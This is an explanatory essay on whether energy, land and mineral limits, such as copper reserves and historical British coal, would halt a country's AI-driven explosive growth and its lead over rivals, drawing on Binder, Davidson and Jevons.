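# Energy, land and mineral limits on a single fast-growing AI economy

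## What repeated doubling demands of a country's resources

If computers and robots could do nearly all the work that people do now, a country's output of physical goods might double every year or two, compared with around thirty years in today's economies. Growth at the faster pace would use up ore, land, water and generating capacity, and a country has a limited supply of each within its borders. A small, recent literature covers which of these would run short, how soon, and whether the shortage would end the fastest-growing country's lead over the others.

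### Machines that build machines

Building more factories does little for growth today because no workers would be free to staff them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, would change this if it could also run robots. Factories would then make the robots that staff them, and a country could reinvest most of its output in more capacity.

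The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, now called the von Neumann growth rate. Suppose an economy's only product is machinery, and each tonne makes 0.7 tonnes of new machinery a year after replacing its own wear. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about twelve months. With hundreds of products, every industry has to grow at the same rate, since steelmakers need electricity and power stations need steel. The calculation looks for the one mix of industries in which each round's output of every good covers the larger inputs of the next round. Binder does this with US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and gets a doubling time of roughly a year.

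Binder makes all of this conditional on AGI and does not say whether it will come in 2030 or 2050. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer analysis behind Binder's article, argues that this forecast implicitly assumes full automation will not happen. In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of real freelance computer projects in *Remote Labor Index*, and the best AI system could finish 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026), by 新智元. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, described a further large gain by Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

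### Exponential and superexponential growth

An economy growing exponentially has a constant doubling time. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader keeps the same lead, meaning the ratio of its output to its rival's at a given moment. Suppose two economies of equal size each double every d years once they begin rapid growth, but one has a head start of h years. Once both are growing, its lead is 2^(h/d). With annual doubling, a two-year head start gives a lead of four.

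Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the simplest formula for it, a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

In this model, the economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. Output becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

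No economy can produce infinite output, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists this prediction among the standard objections to models of this kind. The formula must stop applying at some point, and a shortage of land or energy is one possible reason.

Until it stops, hyperbolic growth widens a larger economy's proportional lead over a smaller one, which exponential growth at a shared rate does not. Suppose two economies, one twice the size of the other, follow the hyperbola with the same k and neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If the larger one first doubles in a year, it will be three times the size of the smaller after twelve months, five times after eighteen and nine times after twenty-one. This widening is the core of Forethought's case that one country could outgrow the rest.

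History gives the hyperbola some support. Davidson notes that growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since 1900. Robots might restore the loop, though perhaps in a weaker form than the formula implies. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. In the hyperbola, one doubling is enough, which is the fast end of that range.

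### Ceilings, speed limits and chokepoints

People who say that an economy will "run out" of something can mean quite different things.

A ceiling is the largest output that a fixed resource, such as land area, can support with a given technology. A country that covered all its spare land with solar panels would have reached a ceiling, though better panels would raise it.

A speed limit is a bound on how fast the supply of an input can grow, however large it can eventually become. Energy payback time, which is how long a system must run to produce the energy used to build it, sets an obvious speed limit for power systems. Even with ample spare land and robot labor, a fleet of solar panels with a payback time of one year needs about eight months to double if it is the only source of energy for making new panels and all its output goes into making them.

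A chokepoint is a stage of supply held by so few producers that one of them can withhold it. According to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), China restricts the export of 14 minerals, from antimony to tungsten, to the United States. A chokepoint gives its holder leverage, the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side cannot quickly replace. An economy that doubles every year could miss two doublings if it took two years to find another supplier.

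The owner of a scarce input can also profit without threatening anyone. Scarcity rent is the income an owner receives above the cost of supplying an input because nobody can reproduce it. The holder of the last good site for a power station collects this rent by selling to the highest bidder.

How much each of these limits matters depends on how easily producers can replace one input with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, no replacement is possible, just as a car needs four wheels however cheap engines become. In the standard formula, if the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one raises output only towards a fixed bound, which disappears when the elasticity is 1 or above.

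### Stocks, flows and reserves

Ore is a stock, so every tonne mined this year leaves one less for later years. Sunlight is a flow, because the amount that arrives each hour doesn't depend on how much was used before. A river is also a flow, but an aquifer that refills over thousands of years is effectively a stock. An economy that reaches the limit of a flow can stay that size indefinitely, while one that exhausts a stock has to recycle, substitute or shrink.

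Mineral stocks are hard to measure. Reserves are deposits worth mining at today's prices and with today's methods, while resources include both reserves and deposits that might become worth mining. *Copper*, a USGS data sheet (Flanagan, 2026), gives world copper reserves of 980 million tonnes and identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes. Geologists estimate that another 3.5 billion tonnes remain undiscovered.

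The boundary between the two categories moves. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2017), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology, and Endogenous Growth*, present data going back to 1792 in which extraction rises exponentially while prices stay broadly stable. They attribute this to mining firms' investment in better extraction methods, which turn poorer deposits into reserves. This is good reason to distrust any forecast that treats reserves as the total supply. It is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because the firms in their data never had to find new ore at anything like that pace.

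A critical mineral is one that a government lists as important to its economy or security and at risk of interrupted supply. The United States added copper and silicon to its list in November 2025. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so a listed mineral is not necessarily scarce in the ground.

### How long a stock lasts

Mining companies and journalists often describe a stock by the number of years it would last at current use. World mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, so reserves of 980 million tonnes would last about 43 years at that rate, but less if use grows.

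With growth the sum goes as follows. Let use today be u tonnes a year and let it double every d years, so that after t years it is u·2^(t/d). Adding up everything used between now and year T gives

total use = (u·d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If the stock would last R years at today's rate, it holds R·u tonnes. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = d · log2(1 + R·ln 2 / d)

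Bartlett (1978) derived the same result in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, but expressed it using the percentage growth rate instead of the doubling time.

For copper with annual doubling, R is 43 and d is 1. The bracket comes to about 31, just under 2⁵ (32), so the reserves last 4.9 years. The table gives results for other stocks and doubling times, using Flanagan's tonnages.

| Copper stock | Years at today's use | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
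|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reserves, at US use | 21 | 17 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| World reserves | 43 | 30 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| World identified resources | 65 | 40 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| World identified and undiscovered resources | 217 | 78 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Ten times world reserves | 426 | 103 | 14.4 | 8.2 |

The date of exhaustion in the last column moves by about four years as the stock, measured in years of supply, grows twentyfold, because the number of doublings a stock can support rises with its logarithm. Multiplying an endowment of any size by ten adds log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Each further doubling uses about as much as all the growth before it, so a discovery that would have supplied a 1990s economy with copper for generations supports a few more doublings.

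The same arithmetic applies to flows such as sunlight. A country that uses one-thousandth of the sunlight it could capture is ten doublings from the ceiling, and ten times as much usable desert would add 3.3 more. Under hyperbolic growth, those extra doublings take little time. If the first doubling took a year, each later one took half as long as the one before, and growth would otherwise reach the ceiling after the fifth, ten times the desert would delay that by about three weeks.

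Natural resources can still matter to national power, even though a country with poor endowments is only a few doublings worse off than a rich one. The leads in question are also only a few doublings, and 3.3 doublings make a tenfold difference in output.

The formula is an idealisation. Bartlett assumed that use would rise steadily until the last tonne was gone, then drop at once to zero. In practice, prices would climb well before that, and buyers would economise, recycle and switch materials, which would delay exhaustion.

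Copper reserves could also run out sooner. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes by the count in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is still in use in buildings, wiring and machines, and a year's mining adds only about 3% to it. Doubling that stock would take another 800 million tonnes, which is most of today's reserves. The 4.9-year figure assumes that mining starts at today's rate and doubles from there, which suits the early years, when the robot industry is small. An economy that tried to double everything it owned each year, using the same materials, would use up the reserves in little more than one doubling.

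### Three views and five questions

All sides in this debate agree that doubling has to stop eventually, but they disagree about what happens to the leading country's position when it reaches a limit. One view is that limits come too late to matter, because the leader will already be far ahead. A second is that limits let rivals catch up, because they can keep doubling after the leader has stopped growing. A third is that power passes to whoever controls the scarce inputs, who may be neither the leader nor its main rival.

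Which view is right depends largely on five questions of fact:

1. How fast can electricity supply grow? Almost every other input takes power to produce, so a speed limit here would slow everything else.
2. How much land, heat and water can a country spare? Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which has to escape from somewhere.
3. Are minerals scarce, or only concentrated in a few places? Real scarcity would mean a ceiling for everyone, while concentration means chokepoints.
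4. How long does a supplier's leverage last? The buyer will be looking for a substitute from the first day of an embargo, possibly with a great deal of machine labour to put on the search.
5. Can a leader draw on resources beyond its borders? World copper reserves are about twenty times those of the United States, worth a little over four doublings to a country that could buy or seize them all.

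## The case that a leader would outgrow its limits

The view that limits come too late to matter draws on work by two researchers, though neither focuses mainly on natural resources. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argues that a modest lead could widen until one country produced nearly everything. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast automated factories could copy themselves. If both are right, a leader could double its economy several times, and leave its rivals far behind, before it ran short of land, ore or power at home.

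### How a modest lead could widen

Davidson's question draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other things large enough for complete world domination. Davidson asks whether a country could gain one through growth alone, rather than by the obvious route of force, and sets aside whether other countries would attack it first.

The argument assumes that every economy follows the same hyperbola once robots can staff its factories, so that the larger one always grows faster. How wide the lead becomes depends on how much the leader can grow before something stops it. If the leader starts r times as large as its rival and grows by a factor of G, the hyperbola gives

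lead = 1 + (r − 1) · G

and the speed of growth drops out. A bloc with 60% of world output starts 1.5 times as large as everyone else combined. After four doublings (G = 16) it is nine times as large, with 90% of the total.

| Leader's share of world output at the start | Doublings to reach 90% | Doublings to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 6.2 |

These figures show roughly how late is "too late", provided the rest of the world trades as one bloc and copies nothing from the leader. If a shortage stopped the leader's growth after five doublings, a country that started with 70% of world output would by then have 98%, but one that started with 51% would have only 70%.

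A leader may need far less than 99%. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's output could amount to thirty years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A bloc with 60% would have twice its rival's output after one doubling, and few national limits would come so soon. Today's economies take about thirty years to double, so the comparison makes most sense if the leader got ahead by inventing things. If it just built twice as many of the same factories, it would have more weapons than its rival, but they would be no more advanced.

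### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

The Forethought essay cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so this figure works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. China might pass half of world output instead, especially if the most advanced AI requires a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together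 already produce more than half.

Resource limits most constrain a country that tries to outgrow the rest of the world alone. Even if output elsewhere stayed constant, the United States would need three doublings to go from a quarter of world output to about 70%, and another 2.6 to reach 90%. Its copper reserves would last for only about four annual doublings of its own use. An alliance starting with 60% of world output needs four doublings to reach 90%, compared with 5.6 for the United States, and has more deposits to draw on.

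A bloc that tries to outgrow the rest of the world also has to hold together. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Twenty-six of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. A country acting alone has only the second safeguard, and it also faces the tightest resource limits.

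### Going without trade

No country makes everything that growth requires. Davidson's example is computer chips, whose production depends on steps carried out in several countries. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, has learned over decades.

Davidson replies that a leader could withstand the loss. If the leader has more than half of world output and the end of trade cuts every country's output to a third, the leader still has more than half and is still on course to outgrow the rest. Recovering from that fall takes 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months for an economy that doubles every year. The leader might avoid this loss, because a credible threat to stop trading would let it insist on terms that kept it ahead. It could also decouple gradually, building its own replacements for imports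 before it stopped buying them, so that output never fell. Davidson finds this last possibility especially plausible.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone loses the same proportion of output. Such a loss leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged whatever its size, so the example only tests whether the leader can tolerate being poorer for a while. If a leader with 60% of world output suffered the threefold fall and its rivals lost nothing, it would produce 20 units to their 40, and hyperbolic growth would then favour the rivals. To keep its majority, a leader with 60% must shrink by less than 1.5 times the factor its rivals do. At 70% the limit is 2.3 times, and at 51% it is barely above 1.

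It's hard to say in general which side would lose more, because much depends on particular goods. A larger bloc usually suffers less from closing its borders because it contains more kinds of producer, which supports Davidson's argument. But if chips need a machine that only one Dutch firm can build, the side that includes the Netherlands has a much larger advantage than Dutch output would suggest.

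An uneven loss would also take longer to repair than the 19-month figure implies. Under hyperbolic growth, an economy that falls to a third of its former output also falls to a third of its former growth rate. If it had been about to double in a year, it would need four years to get back to its old size. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since idle factories can restart quickly once the missing part arrives, but a rival that kept growing would gain a lot in the meantime.

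The leader avoids the fall if it decouples gradually and chooses the timing. Its suppliers would have to keep selling to it throughout, even though they could see it building the plants that will replace them.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others copying its technology, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He also accepts that the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and that others would then catch up unless it had already taken control of new resources, above all in space.

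### How fast robots could multiply

None of this shows how soon the doublings would come. Davidson and his co-author Hadshar made two rough estimates for Forethought in May 2025, assuming today's hardware and no shortage of AI to run it.

One estimate of how fast factories could multiply compares what they produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that value were new equipment, the capital stock would double in about two years. Robots would also work at night, and better management might speed up production by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimated doubling time to a year or less.

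The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at the level of the best people might be worth six workers, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. This is too optimistic, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner expects to recover its cost over ten years. If the economy doubles every year, the factory has to earn back its cost about ten times faster. Building it quickly also costs more. With both corrections, the doubling time is one to two years, or about one year if AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

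Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, and elsewhere in the piece they describe the initial doubling time as "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at some stage. But those industries were small and could draw materials and workers from other industries, which a whole economy can't do.

If robot technology stayed the same, so would the growth rate, and leads would persist without widening. Davidson's argument therefore also depends on machines getting cheaper as factories make more of them.

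Davidson and Hadshar expect enough of this learning to happen before the Earth reaches the number of robots it can support. The Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 5% of the sunlight could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as people. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when they wrote, which leaves room for thirty doublings before the total reaches 100 trillion. Even at the slowest learning rate they consider, those doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days.

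Thirty doublings is a generous count, since robots start from almost nothing. The same 5% of sunlight is about 500 times the power the world uses today, which is only nine doublings. If factories and power stations improve over only those nine doublings, Davidson and Hadshar's range of learning rates implies that growth could end up 3.5 to 500 times as fast. They acknowledge that one slow-improving kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

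### Binder's input-output method

Binder replaces these rough prices with a detailed account of what industries buy. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they bought and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into a table of about 400 industries. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Binder notes that a 1945 forecast made with it came within a couple of percentage points of US steel requirements for 1950.

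The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a balance for every good. A year's output has to cover what other industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and what they add as new equipment. Binder sets household consumption and exports to zero. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the equipment worn out, B the equipment held, and g is the growth rate. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries, all with positive output, satisfies every balance at once.

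A hypothetical economy with two industries, machinery and electricity, shows how growth depends on the amount of machinery that production requires. Producing $1 of machinery a year takes $1 of machinery in the factory and 30 cents of electricity. Producing $1 of electricity a year takes $3 of machinery in the power station, so the factory's 30 cents of electricity takes 90 cents of machinery. Each dollar of new machinery a year therefore requires $1.90 of existing machinery. If a tenth of that wears out each year, replacements take 19 cents of the new dollar, leaving 81 cents for expansion. Dividing 0.81 by 1.90 gives a growth rate of 0.43 a year, or a doubling time of about 20 months. If power stations needed twice as much machinery, the rate would fall to 0.26 and the doubling time would rise to 32 months.

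### Adding robots and computers

Binder then adds two industries that don't appear in the tables, robots and AI data centres, and makes every other industry buy from them in proportion to the wages it pays now. A robot body costs $30,000. Because it works nearly all the time, it does the work of about four full-time employees and pays for itself in six weeks.

The cost of computing is less certain. Binder uses an estimate that a million billion calculations a second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. A server with eight current AI chips does about thirty times that and costs $425,000, including the building, power supply and cooling. On this estimate, it replaces more than a hundred workers.

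The fastest-growing mix of industries is very different from the present US economy. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Because robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, labour costs make little difference at Binder's central prices. Binder also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect, which is harder to reconcile with the longer analysis. In that analysis, the increase cuts the growth rate with plants running around the clock from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, though the economy would still double in a year and a half.

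The table shows what happens to the growth rate as Binder adds one cost after another. The round-the-clock column allows for maintenance stops.

| Costs included so far | Rate per year, current plant use | Doubling time (years) | Rate per year, round the clock | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
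| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary saving | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Lags matter because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

The last row drops the assumption that a country reinvests everything. It uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, and they reinvest roughly half. Binder has little confidence in this model. Countries in a military race might save far more, and after two years a country that saved everything would have about twice the output of a rival that started out equal but saved only half.

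The size of a national lead depends heavily on which row is used. A two-year head start produces a fourfold lead with annual doubling, but a 3.3-fold lead at a rate of 0.59 a year and only a 1.9-fold lead at 0.32. The early part of a head start adds even less, because today's economy has few machine-making industries. A second instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first doubling of energy output would take about four years.

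### Why costlier ore barely slows growth

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig deeper and process more rock, which takes more equipment for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the effect of this by raising the equipment needs of one type of mine at a time. The rate starts at 0.788 and would fall to 0.770 if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, or to 0.712 if mines for iron, gold, silver and most other metal ores did. Binder expects much smaller increases over the first few doublings, which together would lower the rate by about 0.02.

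The reason is that mining, including oil and gas, is only about 1% of US output. Most of the work of making a machine comes after the metal is mined. Oil and gas are the exception, because they account for so much of the equipment used in mining. A tenfold increase for oil and gas would cut the rate by almost half, to 0.410, and Binder expects that a growing economy would have to move to other sources of power, which would slow growth somewhat further.

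This argument is strong if minerals become expensive but weak if they become unavailable. Binder's production recipes are fixed, so every dollar of electric motors requires a set amount of copper. If copper took ten times the effort to get, a country's growth rate would barely change. If the country could get no copper, the same equations imply that it would build no motors, even though copper is a tiny part of their cost. In reality it would switch to aluminium for most purposes, but we can't infer how long that would take from the small size of the mining industry.

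### One country's own deposits

Binder's model contains no limits on trade, such as a foreign supplier refusing to sell. The first instalment treats the economy as closed, but it assumes rather than tests that US industry could produce everything it needs by US methods, including minerals that the country now imports because it has no working mines. The second instalment lets existing trade continue unchanged.

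The tables are also too coarse to show a shortage of a single mineral. They group iron, gold, silver and a range of other ores into one industry, which can expand in the calculation as long as there is enough ore overall, even if one mineral, such as tungsten, has run out.

To judge whether there is enough ore, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the copper needed to double the world's stock of equipment with world reserves and resources. A later instalment, on energy, does the same for the materials in a much larger solar grid. A single country's position could be better or worse. If it could buy from everyone, a country with a quarter of world output could double two more times than a world economy in which every country grew at the same rate before its demand reached the same level. Limited to its own deposits, the United States would lose a little over four doublings for copper.

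Binder writes that without the need for labour, "many countries have raw materials enough for an enormous industrial base", but gives no figures by country. The claim may well be true for the United States, China, Russia, Canada and Australia. But it doesn't obviously help the leader, because rivals with enough raw materials can grow too, and Binder's figures suggest they would grow about as fast. Among 16 rich countries with usable data, which do not include China, the von Neumann growth rate with free labour ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States in the middle at 0.54.

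Binder shows that factories could multiply quickly if materials kept arriving, and Davidson shows what a leader might do with that speed. But neither adds up the resources any one country has in the ground, so the case that a leader would outgrow its national limits is incomplete.

### Objections to the growth estimates

Binder's critics object that the calculation assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017. A third instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replies that this assumption makes the estimate too low. American firms chose their methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low, so they bought durable machines to save labour. A 1947 mill that employed fifty people could use less equipment per tonne of steel than a 2017 mill that employs five, and with cheap robots the older design is better. Firms could also do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll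 departments. With these and similar changes, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

The reply succeeds on speed, but a faster-growing economy also reaches any limit sooner. Binder has not recalculated the effects of depletion for the new methods, and some of the gain comes from building cheap equipment that wears out quickly. Such an economy would have to recycle efficiently or use more ore for each unit of growth.

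The equations also leave out politics. Governments could refuse permits, tax robots or ban them. Binder answers that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere at enormous profit, so if one country held back, another would go ahead. Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. This argument is persuasive for the world as a whole but less reassuring for a particular leader, because if regulation drives the industry to another country, the lead can move with it.

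Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of the same interview with a comment, objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The objection seems fair, because the von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy could grow with every industry in perfect proportion, and Binder's figures assume full automation from the start.

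The economists Jones and Tonetti explain why partial automation might do much less. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1. Machines improve quickly and take over more tasks, but the tasks left to people become "weak links" that limit output, so growth accelerates very slowly.

Binder responds that people freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks too. He also points out that the relevant tasks are those in factories, mines and building sites, so jobs like babysitting don't need to be automated. The twentyfold figure assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, some of which might need rare skills.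 Still, twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, which on Davidson's hyperbola would take a bloc from 60% of world output to just over 90%.

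## The case that limits let rivals catch up

The idea that a leading country could lose its lead by running short of a resource goes back at least to Victorian arguments about coal. Growth theory has since clarified when a shortage stops growth and when research can overcome it.

### Jevons on British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's industrial lead would not last. British mines produced about 80 million of the world's 130 million tons of coal a year. Britain's own use was growing by 3.5% a year, doubling about every twenty years. At that rate the country would burn 100 billion tons in 110 years, but the geologist Edward Hull estimated that only 83 billion lay within 4,000 feet of the surface.

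Jevons did not expect miners to dig all of the coal, because deeper pits cost more to work. He thought fuel would cost twice as much once the average depth reached 2,000 feet, and that growth would falter within a century, long before the coal was gone. He argued that the size of the stock had more effect on how rich Britain would become than on how long its growth would last, and that 50% more coal would postpone the peak by perhaps a generation. The formula for the life of a stock gives an even shorter delay of about twelve years.

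Jevons expected the lead to pass to the United States. Its coalfields covered 37 times the area of Britain's, and coal at Pittsburgh cost between a third and a half of the usual price at European pits. Americans had made little use of this advantage because farming cheap land paid better than factory work. Once settlers had filled the best land, more of them would turn to industry. British emigrants, who had so far grown food and raw materials for Britain, would then compete with it in making iron. He thought crude iron would be the first trade Britain lost.

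Britain already imported cotton, timber and copper ore, but Jevons called the idea of importing coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". Coal was so heavy for its value that fuel shipped from America would cost British factories eight to twelve times what they were paying. Ironmasters therefore carried ore to the fuel. When English woods ran short in the late seventeenth century, part of the iron industry moved to Ireland for the timber and brought ore from England.

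### How Britain lost its lead

Jevons was right that the United States would overtake Britain. Wright (1990), in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879-1940*, reports that the American share of world manufacturing passed the British share between 1880 and 1900, and that the United States led the world in coal after 1900. American iron output passed Britain's early, by 1890, and was larger than that of Britain and Germany combined by 1910, according to *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question*, a study of American trade protection.

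British coal production peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). At 3.5% annual growth, consumption alone would have reached about 467 million tons by 1911. The history in Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) supports Jevons's account of rising costs. Between 1865 and 1913 the number of miners rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while hourly output per miner fell by about a fifth. Seams were getting deeper and thinner, and mine owners were slow to mechanise, with machines cutting only 8.5% of British coal in 1913.

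But the order of events doesn't fit the catch-up argument very well. The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing more than a decade before British coal output peaked. Britain hadn't reached a ceiling, but the United States was growing faster, with a population that had risen by about a third every ten years for decades. More expensive coal may have slowed Britain, but it was at most one of several reasons the United States overtook it.

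Geology doesn't fully explain American success either. David and Wright (1997), in *Increasing Returns and the Genesis of American Resource Abundance*, argue that the United States exploited its potential in almost every industrial mineral far more fully than other countries did. Wright compares world surveys of iron ore from 1910 and 1955. In 1910, Europe and North America had by far the largest reserves. By 1955, geologists had found so much ore elsewhere that North America no longer stood out. Poorly explored countries probably have more ore than published figures suggest, which should encourage anyone hoping to catch up, but also a leader that can send millions of robots to prospect at home.

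Jevons missed several ways of coping with a shortage. He dismissed petroleum as scarcer and less certain than coal, yet oil later replaced coal in the British navy and much of the economy. He also argued that more efficient furnaces and engines would only increase the demand for coal. This happened in Scottish ironworks, where a new process cut the coal needed per ton of iron by about two-thirds, yet total use rose about ninefold between 1830 and 1863. But between 1924 and 1935, efficiency gains left British industry's coal use 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. Jevons also thought imports were impossible, but Britain has imported more coal than it mined since 2001. Its mines produced just 120,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), although plenty of coal remains underground. Britain has stayed rich, though it never regained its industrial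 lead.

These adjustments took decades. British coal output less than quadrupled between 1860 and 1913. An economy that doubled every year would grow by the same factor in less than two years. Whether it could also develop the equivalent of oil in that time depends on how quickly machines can do the research.

### Two countries with the same ceiling

Much else was happening in Britain and America, so a simpler case is useful. Suppose two countries begin with the same output, and each has enough land and minerals to grow 128-fold, or seven doublings. They use the same technology and don't trade. One has a two-year head start.

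If output doubles every year, the leader produces four times as much as the follower by the end of year 2. That ratio holds until year 7, when the leader hits its ceiling. The follower then doubles its output twice more and catches up by year 9.

If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the leader completes all seven in just under two years, a few days before the follower begins. The lead is then 128 to 1. The follower goes through the same seven doublings in the same time and reaches the same ceiling just before the end of year 4.

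| End of year | Lead, doubling every year | Lead, each doubling half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

The follower's growth is a copy of the leader's, shifted by two years, so it always reaches the ceiling two years after the leader does. Acceleration makes the lead much larger but doesn't make it last longer. For most of those two years, the follower hardly seems to be catching up. A year after the leader stops, the follower is still 64 times smaller, and it makes up the whole difference in the following year. A shorter head start makes the peak lead smaller and ends it sooner. With a six-month head start, the accelerating leader would be about 33 times ahead when it stopped, and its rival would draw level six months later.

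A follower that starts smaller needs more time, particularly under hyperbolic growth. Starting at half the leader's size, it would take about four years to reach the ceiling that the leader reached in two. If it also started two years late, it would catch up four years after the leader stopped growing.

The same reasoning applies to the bloc that grows from 60% to 90% of world output in four doublings. Suppose its first doubling takes a year, the rest of the world starts at the same time, and the two sides have equal ceilings. If the bloc reaches its ceiling after those four doublings, the rest of the world catches up one year later. So how long a country can expect to keep 90% of world output depends heavily on how far away the ceiling is.

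### When ceilings differ

Now suppose the follower's land and minerals would support 512-fold growth, four times as much as the leader's. If its output doubles every year, it still catches up in year 9, but it keeps growing until year 11 and ends with four times the leader's output. The head start does not affect this final ratio, which equals the ratio of the two endowments. A leader with little land might therefore end up well behind a country it once outproduced many times over.

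If this rule were applied to coal alone, the US economy would be 37 times the size of Britain's. The real ratio is about eight, the round figure Forethought uses. Both countries found other fuels, and neither is close to any limit on output.

The resources available to a country also depend on where its borders run and what it can buy. Wright notes that Europe as a whole produced 30 to 50% more coal and iron ore than the United States just before the First World War, so a united Europe would have been a match for America. He also finds that cheaper transport and lower trade barriers have since largely cut the link between a country's own minerals and its industries. The ratio of endowments determines the outcome only for inputs that countries can't or won't trade.

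The example also holds technology constant. If the leader keeps making discoveries after it reaches its resource limits, its maximum output rises and the follower has further to go.

### How a fixed input limits output

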